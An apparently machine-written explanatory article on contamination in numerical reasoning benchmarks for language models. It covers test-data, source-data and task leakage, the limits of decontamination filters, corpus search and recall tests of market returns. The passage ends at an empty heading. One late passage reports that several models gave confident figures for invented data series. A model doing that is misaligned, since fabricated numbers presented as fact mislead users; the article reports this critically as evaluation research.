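# Contamination and Leakage in Numerical Reasoning Benchmarks for Language Models

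## What do numerical reasoning benchmarks test, and what counts as contamination?

A numerical reasoning benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that tests how well a language model looks up, compares, summarises, calculates or predicts figures. Each question with its answer is an item, and the model's score is the share of items it gets right. Contamination is exposure during training to material that makes this score a poor measure of the ability being tested.

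Language models learn by predicting text from a training corpus. A large model's corpus contains trillions of tokens (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a few digits). Developers collect much of that text from the web, which contains share prices, weather records, school exercises and published benchmarks. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) argues that even a small contaminated share of a trillion-token corpus can undermine a reported score.

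A model's training corpus also has a knowledge cutoff, an approximate date after which it contains little or nothing. The cutoff usually falls months before the model's release. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, gave September 2021 as the end of the training data for a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in March 2023. A dataset published after the cutoff may still have entered the training data. Li and Flanigan found that later GPT-3 models did notably well on a collection of US central-bank texts officially released after the models' cutoff. The collection's creators had tried their data on GPT-3 models before publishing it, and Li and Flanigan suspected that OpenAI had trained on the text they entered.

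Whether a test item counts as "new" depends on the ability the evaluator wants to measure. If a model is asked to add 6.755 and −1.225 and returns 5.53, the answer is evidence of the ability to add only if the model had no other way to get it. The model may have seen the numbers before, but the step from question to answer must be new. A question about a table can use an old table, provided the model still has to read it. For a prediction, the model must not have had access to the outcome.

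### NumericBench

*Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced NumericBench, a benchmark of six datasets. Two contain real records. The stock tables come from Eastmoney, a Chinese financial website, and give eighteen attributes over time, such as opening price, closing price and trading volume. The weather tables come from Open-Meteo, a free weather-data service. The other four are synthetic and come from generators, programs that produce items and answers from rules and random numbers.

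| Dataset | Items | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Stock tables | 3,000 | On how many days from 31 July to 13 December 2024 did the share close above its opening price? |
| Weather tables | 3,000 | What was the average temperature on days when relative humidity exceeded 78.56%? |
| Number lists | 3,000 | At which position does −3095 first occur in the list? |
| Number sequences | 500 | Which number comes next after 0.34, 3, 6, …, 111? |
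| Arithmetic pairs | 12,000 | What is 6.755 + (−1.225), to two decimal places? |
| Mixed strings | 2,000 | How many numbers are there in "effV2x98o7Lo"? (Three: 2, 98 and 7.) |

For the lists, stock tables and weather tables, Li and colleagues wrote question templates with blanks for details such as dates and thresholds. Some templates test retrieval (finding a value), some comparison and some summary (counting or averaging). One comparison question is which of the 45 days with the highest trading value had the lowest closing share price. To answer it, a model has to rank all the days by trading value, then compare closing prices among the top 45. The prompt includes the whole table, and stock prompts average about 27,500 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any one question.

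The model must produce the number itself on the arithmetic pairs and mixed strings. On the other tasks it chooses among eight options, so random guessing scores 12.5% on average. The options can be too close together for a rough estimate to help much. In one item, the model must add up the positions of the 30 smallest numbers in a list and choose from 1566, 1572 (the correct answer), 1575, 1573, 1577, 1564, 1569 and 1567.

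The ten models that Li and colleagues tested in early 2025 did badly. GPT-4o chose the right option on 37.5% of the stock retrieval items, 33.0% of the stock comparison items and 17.4% of the stock summary items. Its 64.2% on weather comparison was the highest score by any model on any multiple-choice task. Three undergraduates scored 100% on every retrieval, comparison and summary task. GPT-4o counted correctly in 18.2% of the 50-character mixed strings and 4.2% of the 200-character ones.

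The students scored 52.6% on the sequences, and no model scored above 19.0%. Random guessing on 500 items would score between about 9.6% and 15.4% in 95% of cases, so GPT-4o's 14.6% is not evidence that it can continue a sequence. If a later model scored 90%, we could not tell from the score alone whether it was much better than undergraduates at finding rules or had practised on the same rules in training.

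Some of the 2025 weather retrieval scores look odd. DeepSeek-V3 scored 10.9% and GLM-4-Long 8.4%, both further below chance than random guessing would normally produce. Some answers may have been marked wrong for their format, or the items may have been faulty. The research group behind the benchmark later updated its weather retrieval files, so these scores may not describe the current version. By the time the paper appeared in a conference volume in July 2025, Li and colleagues had also renamed the ability that the sequences test from "logical reasoning" to "multi-step reasoning".

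*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) reports results on parts of NumericBench for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, which newer models have since overtaken. On plain arithmetic they scored 84.2%, 71.0% and about 77%, respectively. On lists of 100 numbers, GPT-5.4 scored 98.3%, Gemini 3 between 66% and 69% depending on its reasoning setting, and Claude Opus 4.6 33.9%. The published scores leave out the stock tables, weather tables and sequences, where leaked records or familiar rules could help models most.

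The nearest substitute for sequences is *BeyondBench* (2025), which generates its own items. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, averaged 60% on its geometric sequences and 90% on its prime-number sequences. The 60% average had a standard deviation of 49 points, as it would if the model got everything right on three-fifths of the sequence variants and nothing right on the rest. The model also scored exactly 60% for following instructions on those items, so the failures may have had more to do with the form of the answer than with the mathematics. The items differ from NumericBench's, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the near-chance sequence scores of early 2025 are out of date.

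The 2025 and 2026 results also differ in their risk of contamination. Li and colleagues tested their models before releasing the items, so those models cannot have trained on the published files. Ni tested models that came out after the files were public, so higher scores could reflect better arithmetic, exposure to the answers, or both. Claude scored 33.9% on the short lists, which suggests that it had not memorised that part of the benchmark wholesale.

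### Calculating in text and running code

A score also depends on what the evaluator lets the model do between reading the question and answering it. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares the same models with and without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications right to fifteen significant digits. With maximal reasoning it got 97.8%. Standard deviations remained difficult even then, at 34.4%. (Extended reasoning does not always help. It moved Gemini 3 from 77.0% to 77.2% on NumericBench arithmetic in Ni's test.)

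Running code is a bigger change. The model writes a short program and a computer executes it, so the arithmetic is exact. As Ni points out, the model still has to pick out the right quantities and set up the right equation, but it no longer does the calculation itself. *FinanceReasoning* (2025) gives an example with financial word problems. DeepSeek-R1 planned each solution, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned the plan into a Python program. Together they reached 87.82% accuracy and corrected 91.7% of the numerical calculation errors.

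If a model can run code, a score of 100% on NumericBench's multiplication items shows that it can write code to multiply two numbers. A correct answer to the question about the 45 busiest trading days shows that it can translate an English sentence into a sort and a filter. These abilities are arguably more useful than mental arithmetic, but they are different, so a score needs to be reported with whether the model could run code. Access to code also changes the contamination problem, because memorized answers to particular sums then help little, while practice on the same question templates can still help the model write the right program.

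### Closed-book, table-supplied and forecasting questions

NumericBench's stock data include a record for 19 June 2024, when a share opened at 9.40 yuan and closed at 9.79. An evaluator can turn that record into very different kinds of questions.

In a closed-book question, the evaluator asks for the closing price on 19 June 2024 and supplies no data. Only stored knowledge can help. If the model answers 9.79, it has shown recall, meaning that it produced a figure from what it stored in training without deriving it from the prompt. Prior exposure to the source is then the whole explanation of success. That is fine if the evaluator wants to measure recall, and fatal if the evaluator wants to measure calculation. (How much of a real price series models can recall is something that researchers have measured separately.)

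In a table-supplied question, the prompt contains all the figures needed for the answer. For example, the evaluator might give the model a full table of share prices and ask on how many days the share closed above its opening price. Remembering the price on 19 June would barely help, because that price is already in the table. The model still has to find the count, which depends on a date range that the template filled in, and it's unlikely that any web page ever stated the answer. Memory can help with some questions. If the evaluator asks on which date the share reached its highest price of the year, a news report may well have named the day, and a model that had memorized the report could answer without using the table. Such questions are rare in NumericBench because its templates mostly use arbitrary thresholds and ranges.

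Questions that supply their data in a table are difficult because the model must read and calculate, and models have improved at both. In *Evaluating LLMs’ Ability to Understand Numerical Time Series for Text Generation*, Arai, Ishigaki and colleagues (2025) tested a range of models on eighteen such tasks, using 2,360 series on subjects such as crime rates and national debt. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, found the maximum, the overall average and the overall sum essentially every time, with a 5% tolerance on the calculations. GPT-4o got half of the sums right. But o1 managed only 23% when it had to average the values between two given years, which looks like a small variation on the overall average.

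In a forecasting question, the evaluator supplies the table up to 18 June and asks for the next day's close. The table does not determine the answer, so a forecaster who hasn't seen the outcome will often be wrong. A model that has memorized the actual close will answer correctly and appear to forecast well. Researchers use the term lookahead bias for this inflated accuracy on past events, which occurs because the training data already included the outcome. Prior exposure helps as much here as in a closed-book question, but it is harder to notice because the prompt is full of figures that the model could have used.

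Recent benchmarks separate these abilities more carefully. *STQA* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 31,400 questions on 4,417 stocks, divided into historical queries, numerical forecasts and reasoning about forecasts, such as whether a share will close above some threshold next month. It uses 700 consecutive trading days per stock from price tables covering 2021 to 2023, so a language model from 2026 may well have been trained on the "future" prices. In the paper's own system, however, the language model passes the price history to a separate forecasting model, which makes memorised prices less likely to affect the prediction. lfqian's *pre_test* has 12,838 four-option questions on 49 US economic and market series. The questions run from 1999 to 2026, so evaluators can compare a model's accuracy on years before and after its cutoff.

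A task described as a forecast can still be a table-supplied calculation. Arai and colleagues objected that open forecasting has no definitive answer, so they told models to predict the next value by linear regression, which extends the straight line that best fits the data. The answer then follows from the table, and the real future value may be the wrong answer, even if the model remembers it. o1 answered 56% of these questions correctly and GPT-4o 26%. NumericBench's sequences are an intermediate case. The prompt gives all the figures but not the rule, so a model that has met the rule before has an advantage over one that must work it out.

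### Test items, source records and similar tasks

Training data can also overlap with a benchmark in several ways. In test-data contamination, the training data include the test items or close copies of them. This could happen with NumericBench because TreeAILab offers all the benchmark's files for download on Hugging Face. The sample entry in TreeAILab's documentation contains a question about A + B, the values 6.755 and −1.225, and the answer, 5.53. If a developer's web crawler copies such a file into a training corpus, the model gets the question together with its answer. Public availability does not prove that any developer trained on the files.

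Researchers have sometimes found test data in the training corpus. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) examined Tabula-8B, a language model trained on about four million tables to predict a missing entry in a row. All 753 rows of one of its test sets, on women's employment in the United States, were in the training corpus with the answers filled in. The model's 99.6% accuracy on that set is therefore not evidence that it can predict entries it has not seen.

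Source-data leakage means that the training data included the public records used to build the benchmark items, though it may not have included the items themselves. A model trained on a web page with Eastmoney's prices for June 2024 may have memorized the closing price of 9.79 yuan without having been trained on any NumericBench question. Whether this contaminates a test depends on the kind of question. The leak reveals the answer to a closed-book question and may reveal the answer to a forecast, but it probably doesn't help a model count days in a supplied table.

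Sometimes a test item is nearly identical to its source record. In one of Tabula-8B's tests, the model saw the date and Bitcoin's opening, high, low and adjusted closing prices for that day, and had to say which quarter of the price range the closing price fell in. Gorla and Puduppully found individual test records, including the closing price, in up to four separate parts of the corpus. The model scored 99.1%, but this can't be attributed to memory alone, because the adjusted close is usually almost equal to the close and a model could have inferred the answer from the prompt.

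A comparison model helps separate the two explanations. Gorla and Puduppully took Tabula-8B's base language model and trained it on general instructions plus 10,000 examples of the quarter-range answer format, but not on the large table corpus. They scored both models by how far they beat always giving the most common answer. On twelve stock and financial datasets, Tabula-8B beat that baseline by 66.1 points and the comparison model beat it by 48.2. On fourteen other datasets, the margins were about equal, at 6.5 and 6.7 points. Both models could use the shortcut, so it alone does not explain why Tabula-8B's advantage appeared only on financial data, but memory of widely copied price records would explain it.

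The same researchers identified a subtler case in exercise logs, where the task was to name the day of the week for a workout. They found none of the logs they searched for in the corpus, but a search for "2021-11-30" together with "Tuesday" returned 844 matching records in unrelated tables. They call this "task leakage". It resembles source-data leakage because the leaked information is a public fact that determines the answer, and a search for copies of the test items would have missed it.

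Task contamination is something else. Here the model trained on many other examples of the same kind of task, for instance from the same generator. Imagine that a developer writes a program that follows NumericBench's sequence rules, produces a million sequences with their next numbers, and trains a model on them after removing the 500 test items. The model has met neither the items nor any source records, and its score will still probably rise. (If the rules allow only a small pool of sequences, some test items may also come back by accident.)

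The effect can be large. On the quarter-range tasks, Gorla and Puduppully's comparison model beat the strategy of always giving the most common answer by an average of 5.6 points before they added the 10,000 format examples and by 25.8 points afterwards, even though the examples came from datasets outside the test.

*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) defines similar categories in mathematical notation. Write D_test for the test set, P_test for the distribution from which its items come, and D_con for the contaminating part of the training data. Exact contamination means that D_con is a subset of D_test. Semantic-level contamination means that for every test item x there is some x′ in D_con with the same meaning. Both are test-data contamination. In domain-level contamination D_con comes from approximately the same distribution P_test, which is close to task contamination. Source-data leakage has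 no obvious place in the scheme, because there the corpus holds the ingredients of the items and no items at all. The resulting inflation is the gap

Perf(f_con, D_test) − Perf(f_clean, D_test),

where Perf is the score, f_con is the model that trained on the contaminating data and f_clean is one that did not. The definition is clear enough, but outside evaluators rarely have an f_clean to test.

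It is debatable whether training on similar tasks should count as contamination. Children learn long division by practising it, and we don't consider their exams contaminated as a result. Li and Flanigan objected more narrowly to researchers describing models as solving tasks from few or no examples when the training data already contained examples of those tasks. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that has seen 3 questions in the style of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may still need several steps of reasoning to solve a fourth question, while the second may only be completing a familiar pattern when it solves its 10,001st. On this view, the imagined developer with a million sequences can fairly claim that the model continues sequences of that type, but would need to test it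 on new rules to show that it can work out an unfamiliar one.

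## How do public records and test items reach training data?

Web text reaches a training corpus mainly through crawls, in which a program follows links from page to page and stores the text it finds. Developers often start with Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages, then filter it and add other sources such as code from GitHub.

### From the provider to the corpus

The closing prices in NumericBench's stock tables appear on Eastmoney and on many other finance sites, and a crawler may copy them from any of these. It may also miss them, because many such sites load their figures with a script after the page opens, and a crawler that stores only the initial text gets an empty table. But copies spread. Analysts download a share's history as a CSV file (plain text with one row per line and commas between the values) and upload it to GitHub with their code. They also share notebooks,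 documents that show code together with its output, which often print the first few rows of a table. Dataset hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face host more copies. News reports usually quote single figures, such as the closing price on the day of a crash, though many outlets may repeat the same one. (How many repetitions a model needs before it stores a figure is a separate question.)

Li and colleagues collected their weather data through Open-Meteo's API, which returns data when a program requests a particular place and period. A crawler that only follows links will rarely make such a request, so the data is more likely to reach training sets second-hand, through a student's project on GitHub, a spreadsheet on a dataset hub, or a news report of a record temperature. Official station records are a poor substitute because Open-Meteo's figures come largely from weather models. A nearby station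 may report a similar temperature for the same hour, but often not the same one.

Other tables have certainly reached training data. The four million tables used to train Tabula-8B, the model that Gorla and Puduppully examined, came from Common Crawl and GitHub. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched large web corpora for test items from 24 benchmarks and traced how some had got there. Problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, were on the web before anyone made them into a benchmark. Items from GSM8K had reappeared in material that reused the benchmark, and blogs and papers had quoted items from other tests as examples.

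NumericBench items can reach training data in similar ways. Li and colleagues' paper includes sample records and questions, and the files TreeAILab posted on Hugging Face contain tables, questions and answers together. The synthetic number lists have no outside source, so they can reach training data only through those files or copies of them.

### What each part of an item gives away

A test item has four parts that can leak separately. The question about how many days a share closed above its opening price illustrates how they differ.

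| Part | Likely routes | What a model could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Table: the daily prices | Finance sites, spreadsheets, notebooks, dataset hubs; single figures from news reports | Answers to closed-book questions and to "forecasts" of later rows |
| Question: the wording, with its date range | The benchmark's paper and files; quizzes that reuse them | Familiarity with the phrasing and with what it asks for |
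| Answer: the count, or the letter of the right option | The benchmark file and its copies | The mark itself, without reading the table |
| Rule: keep the dates in range, compare two columns, count | Programming tutorials, spreadsheet lessons, forum answers, generated exercises | A method that works on any such table |

The parts also become public at different times. A share's closing price was public on the day of trading, while the questions and answers appeared in early 2025.

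Training data can also include the questions without the tables. Li and colleagues printed their nine sets of questions in their paper's appendix, so a corpus that includes the paper contains the templates but not the price histories. The answers are less likely to appear on their own, because they depend on arbitrary dates and thresholds. The rules, such as filtering rows and then averaging a column, are taught in introductory data analysis courses.

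### Models that reproduce table rows

*Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that language models can reproduce public data tables. In its main test, row completion, the tester shows the model several consecutive rows from a random position in a table's CSV file and asks for the next row, word for word. The tester compares the output with the real row, then repeats the procedure elsewhere in the file.

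Reproducing a row correctly is evidence of memorization only if the model could not have worked the row out. If the rows follow a pattern, a model can continue them without having seen the file. If a row contains six random digits, a guess has a one-in-a-million chance of matching them all, so a model that repeatedly gets such rows right must have seen them before.

Price and weather tables mix values that are easy to guess with values that are hard to guess. The next date in a stock table is easy to predict. The closing price is harder, but a share that opens at 9.40 yuan has only about forty possible closing prices within 2% of that figure, so a model will sometimes guess right. Reproducing the exact trading volume, which may run to seven or eight digits, is much better evidence that the table was in the training data. In a weather table, cloud cover is often exactly 0% or 100%, so a correct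 value is weak evidence.

Bordt and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on six popular datasets that had been on the web before 2021. Both models could continue the opening rows of all six. When asked to complete random rows, GPT-4 showed clear evidence of memorization for the datasets on Titanic passengers, diabetes patients, wines and iris flowers, but not for those on Adult income and California housing. The better recall of opening rows is consistent with the data reaching training through notebooks, which often print the top of a table. Another dataset, on credit risk, was available only to people who registered. The models could give its column names but could not reproduce its rows, perhaps because the registration page had kept crawlers out.

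Memorisation affected scores. When predicting which Titanic passengers survived, GPT-4 was right 96% of the time on the original data and 82% of the time after Bordt and colleagues slightly changed irrelevant digits and disguised the names. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 79%. Across the memorised datasets, such changes lowered accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points, but they made no significant difference on datasets published after 2021.

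Forecasts of financial series also got worse after the training cutoff. The models saw 20 days of values and predicted the next day's. GPT-4's typical error on the NASDAQ share index was 0.07% for 2020, a turbulent year that its training data covered, and 1.30% for 2022, which came after its cutoff. Repeating the previous day's value would have given a slightly lower error of 1.20% in 2022.

Later results are more mixed. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o recovered the column names of a public heart-disease dataset, including unusual ones such as "ST_Slope", and produced realistic rows. The names suggest that GPT-4o's training data included the file, but the rows are weak evidence because a model can generate realistic rows without having been trained on the file.

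In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) repeated the row-completion test on six newer open models, most of them much smaller than GPT-4. None completed any of the 250 Adult rows, and the best model on Titanic completed 12 of 250. On the iris data, one model completed 182 rows and another only 5.

Silvestri and colleagues then made the task easier by hiding a fifth of the values in a row and offering five options for the missing ones. Every model they listed beat random guessing on both Adult and Titanic. Some of this advantage probably came from having learned which values are typical, since the models still did fairly well on Titanic after the researchers had broken the links between columns. The results are therefore stronger evidence of familiarity with the data than of memory of particular rows. They also show that a failed row completion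 is weak evidence that a model did not train on a table, since it may have trained on the table and be unable to reproduce it.

### Why text-matching filters miss copies

Developers try to remove test items from training data, which is called decontamination. They usually search for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. With n set to 13, a filter might delete any training document that shares 13 consecutive words with a test question. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) surveyed published model reports in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* and found values of n from 10 for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI instead looked for matching 50-character strings when it trained GPT-4. Only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentioned filtering by meaning, and it did not explain how.

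String matching works well on copied prose but badly on tables. Li and colleagues print one record as "date: 2024-06-19, close_price: 9.79, open_price: 9.4". A spreadsheet might have the same facts as "2024-06-19,9.40,9.79". The longest string they share is the date with its comma, which is eleven characters. Rounding 9.79 to 9.8 breaks another match, and so does changing units, as when a dew point of 26.25°C becomes 79.25°F on an American site. Eastmoney is a Chinese-language site, so its column headings will not match the English ones in the benchmark.

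Paraphrase defeats the filter in the same way. "How many days had the close price higher than the open price" shares almost no wording with "count the sessions in which the share finished up on its opening". Developers could catch more by shortening the required match, but they would also delete a lot of uncontaminated text. For example, NumericBench's sequence question is "What is the next number in the sequence?", which must appear in thousands of school exercises.

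Even a perfect filter for test items would leave the price histories in the training data. They are public facts, and a developer may well want a model to know them.

### Soft contamination

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much test material gets past these filters. They use the term soft contamination for training on "semantic duplicates", examples with the same substance as a test item but different wording. They define duplicates broadly, to include any training example where learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item.

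They searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its corpus. The search covered a 1% sample of the general training text and all of the material for later training stages, about 260 gigabytes altogether. A separate model turned each passage and test item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The researchers compared embeddings u and v by cosine similarity,

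cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which approaches 1 as the two lists point in the same direction. For each test item they took up to 100 close matches from each of five training datasets. One AI judge decided which were semantic duplicates, and a stronger one checked the positives.

All the problems they tested from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate. So did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-competition site. One MBPP exercise asks for the volume of a sphere, and the search found the same formula in another programming language. (As written, that code probably gives the wrong volume, because many languages round 4/3 down to 1.)

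The judge accepted about 40% of the close MBPP matches, and in a hand-labelled sample it wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates. These rates matter because each problem had so many candidates that a careless judge could have found a duplicate for almost any problem. The definition of a duplicate is more open to doubt, because in 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs the two problems had different statements and shared only an algorithm, which many people would call ordinary teaching material.

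No single published filtering method removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. All the methods together removed 10.87% for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP.

Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the murder mysteries in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86–88%, and it rose as much on the half with no rewritten versions in the training data. The model had evidently learned how this kind of puzzle works, so the result looks more like task contamination than memory of particular items. Training on passages that were only similar in topic made little difference.

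The gains varied by benchmark. Rewritten logic-grid puzzles barely helped, and one heavily altered set lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Duplicates of MBPP exercises raised accuracy by about 7 points on unseen exercises. They also raised it by nearly 12 points on a different programming benchmark, which is hard to explain as only an artefact of the test.

A further experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of passages were duplicates of a given MBPP item, which gives 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples. The researchers put four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries into a training set of 10,000 examples, and compared the result with a clean set and one containing exact copies. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 mysteries was as follows.

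| Model | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points in each case. The number of duplicates was realistic for any one mystery, but together they made up 5% of the training set. Olmo's gap is also less reliable than the others, since it was absent after five passes and appeared partly because the clean model got worse.

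None of these benchmarks uses stock or weather tables, so the size of the effect may not carry over, though the mechanism plausibly does. A model can learn the rule behind the NumericBench question from a programming exercise that counts the rows in which one column exceeds another, and a filter that searches for Eastmoney's prices or Li and colleagues' wording would not remove that exercise.

### Searching a training corpus

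When a corpus is public, researchers can search it for a test item. Reading tens of terabytes for each query would take far too long, so Xu and colleagues built Infini-gram mini, which indexes the corpus. Its index is a compressed form of a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the places where "closed at 9.79" occurs are next to each other in this list, so a computer can find and count them without reading the rest. The index takes up 44% as much space as the text and lets researchers count a short phrase in 46 terabytes within seconds.

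To test a benchmark, Xu and colleagues cut each question into overlapping 50-character strings and calculated the share that occurs in the corpus. They call an item "dirty" if the share is at least 80%. They could also open the matching documents to check for the answer. In one Common Crawl dump from January 2025, 58% of the dirty items appeared with the question and answer exactly as in the benchmark, and about 30% appeared without the correct answer.

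The amount of contamination can change abruptly from one crawl to the next. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* lists 0.7% of GSM8K's items as dirty in the dump for week 18 of 2025, 74.2% in week 21 and 7.3% in week 26. The week 21 crawl may have included a page with most of the test set on it. A developer who used only the week 18 dump would, by luck, have got a corpus almost free of GSM8K items.

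Exact search, like exact filtering, misses reworded text. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search tool that also accepts similar wording, and lists 36 test items that only this softer search flagged. Manual checks confirmed semantic contamination in some of them. Softer matching may be less useful for figures, since 9.79 and 9.97 look alike but are different prices. A better search would find documents that contain both a given date and a given price, whatever the layout. Infini-gram mini handles such combined queries poorly, though an earlier, larger version handles them well.

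Even so, an open corpus allows findings that would otherwise be impossible. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic benchmark, a set of logic-grid puzzles, in data for Olmo 3's final training stage. Olmo 3's reported score on the benchmark rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and the researchers think the copies probably caused the increase. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

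Outsiders cannot inspect a closed model's training data. They can search Common Crawl to establish that a price table or test item was there for a developer to collect, but this does not show whether the developer used that dump, whether the page survived filtering, or how many times the model trained on it. Nor can they rule out an item because it is missing from the public web, since developers also use licensed data, generated exercises and sometimes text that users have typed in. A published description of the filter does not establish whether an item was included, because it does not list the documents that remained. Outsiders can only run statistical tests on the model's outputs.

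## How accurately can models recall market, economic and weather figures?

One way to test a closed model's memory is to ask it closed-book questions. In *NumLeak*, Kotawala (2026) gave models the name of a public data series and a month, and asked for the value. The main series was the US market excess return, which is the month's percentage return on the American stock market minus the return on short-term government debt. The economist Kenneth French publishes it free online, along with related series he developed with Eugene Fama. Kotawala gave the models no web search or other tools and told them to reply with only a signed number, such as −3.12.

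### Measuring recall of market returns

Kotawala used four measures of accuracy, because each can mislead on its own.

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation (r) | How closely the answers and the true returns rise and fall together, from −1 to 1 | A model that gave exactly half of every return would score 1 |
| Mean absolute error | The average size of the miss, in percentage points | Guesses also score well if the series barely moves |
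| Near-exact answers | The share of answers within 0.25 percentage points of the truth | A miss of 0.3 points counts the same as a miss of 20 |
| Sign accuracy | The share of answers with the right direction | The market rises in most months, so always answering "up" does fairly well |

If x_t is the true return in month t, a_t is the model's answer, and x̄ and ā are their averages over n months, then

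r = Σ(x_t − x̄)(a_t − ā) / √[Σ(x_t − x̄)² × Σ(a_t − ā)²]

and the mean absolute error is (1/n) Σ|a_t − x_t|.

The market's monthly return has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. If returns follow a bell curve, a model that always guessed the long-run average would land within 0.25 percentage points of the actual return in about 4% of months. Three of the four models below came that close far more often. Each row combines three random samples of 40 months from 1963 to 2022.

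| Model | Answers | r | Within 0.25 points | Right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 120 | 0.99 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 117 | 0.97 | 35.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 120 | 0.94 | 47.5% | 89.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 120 | 0.57 | 11.7% | 73.3% |

The models' ranking depends on the measure. GPT-5.4 was nearly exact more often than Sonnet, but it had a lower correlation and got the direction wrong more often. It seems to have memorized many months almost exactly and missed others badly. In a separate sample of 40 months, Opus had a mean absolute error of 0.29 points.

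Forty months is a small sample, and the correlations varied between samples. GPT-5.4's was 0.70 in Kotawala's first sample and between 0.90 and 0.96 in the three later ones, while Haiku's ranged from 0.24 to 0.74. Smaller OpenAI models did worse than GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation was 0.65 and GPT-5.4-nano's was −0.32, which is consistent with nano having no memory of the series, but Kotawala tested each of them on only one sample.

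### Memory or plausible guesses?

A model that knows stock market history could guess that October 1987 was terrible without having memorized the figure. To see how far such guessing could go, Kotawala asked models for figures from five less famous series in the same library. These series measure, for example, how much small companies outperformed large ones, or how much recent winners outperformed recent losers. Opus was within 0.25 points on 3% to 12% of these questions, compared with 68% for the market return in the same round of tests. No model exceeded 15% on any of the five series.

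Opus showed some recall of the small-company and winners-and-losers series, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.45 respectively over three samples. It did worse on these than on the market, which suggests that its market result doesn't simply reflect an ability to invent realistic returns.

The gap also makes it unclear where Opus got the market figures. French publishes the market series and the small-company series side by side in one file, so a model that had memorized the file should be able to recall both. Opus did best on a different series, the S&P 500 index of large American companies, where all 40 of its answers were within 0.25 points. The true S&P 500 returns have a correlation of 0.99 with French's market series. When Kotawala asked for the return on the broad US market above Treasury bills, without mentioning Fama or French, Opus again came within 0.25 points in 68% of months. It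 may have been recalling well-known index returns and adjusting them. If so, removing every copy of French's file from the training data would have made little difference to the score.

Other models also recall the famous S&P 500 more accurately than French's market series. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within 0.25 points of the actual figure in 55% of months for the S&P 500 and 15% for French's series. For Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the shares were 45% and 8%.

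Kotawala also asked models about series that do not exist, such as the "Gleason-Zeta volatility-conditioned residual factor". Three Anthropic models refused all 180 questions. Five models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta gave a number in 295 of 300 cases. GPT-5.4-nano answered every time, although it had shown no memory of the real market series. A confident number from one of these five models is therefore not evidence of memory unless it has been checked against the true value.

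GPT-5.4's token probabilities are more informative than its text. OpenAI's interface reports the probabilities of the likeliest tokens, from which Kotawala calculated the entropy,

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the probability of token i. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and 1 bit when it is split evenly between two. Over the first two tokens of each answer, it averaged 0.21 bits for the market return, 0.78 for a little-known real series and 1.14 for invented ones. GPT-5.4 gave equally precise-looking answers in all three cases, but its probabilities were much more spread out when it was making the number up.

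If the answers come from memory, they should stop when the training data stops. Kotawala asked Opus and Sonnet about the 14 months from January 2025 to February 2026, which were near or beyond the end of their training data. Opus gave a number for eight of these months and Sonnet for three, though both had answered almost every question about earlier months. Half of Opus's eight answers were within 0.25 points of the true figure. Sonnet's answers had a correlation of 0.98 with the true figures, but this means very little with only three months. The refusals are better evidence that the answers come from memory, but they also depend on the tendency of Anthropic's models to refuse, and a model that invents returns for nonexistent series might have kept answering.

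Kotawala also gave Sonnet 60 pairs of months and asked which month in each pair had the higher market return. Sonnet chose a month in 40 cases and was right in 21 (52.5%). When a stricter prompt forced it to choose every time, it was right in 55% of cases. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, yet the returns Sonnet gave for individual months were accurate enough to put most pairs in the right order. Sonnet had to answer with only the month's name, so it couldn't write down both returns before choosing. An evaluator who used only comparison questions to look for memorized prices would have wrongly concluded that Sonnet had memorized none.

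Asking for reasoning also made recall worse. When Kotawala told Sonnet to think step by step about past returns before answering, its correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.78, and its share of near-exact answers from 34% to 15%. Extended reasoning usually helps with calculation, but a model can't work out a past return by reasoning; it has to remember it.

### An experiment with invented returns

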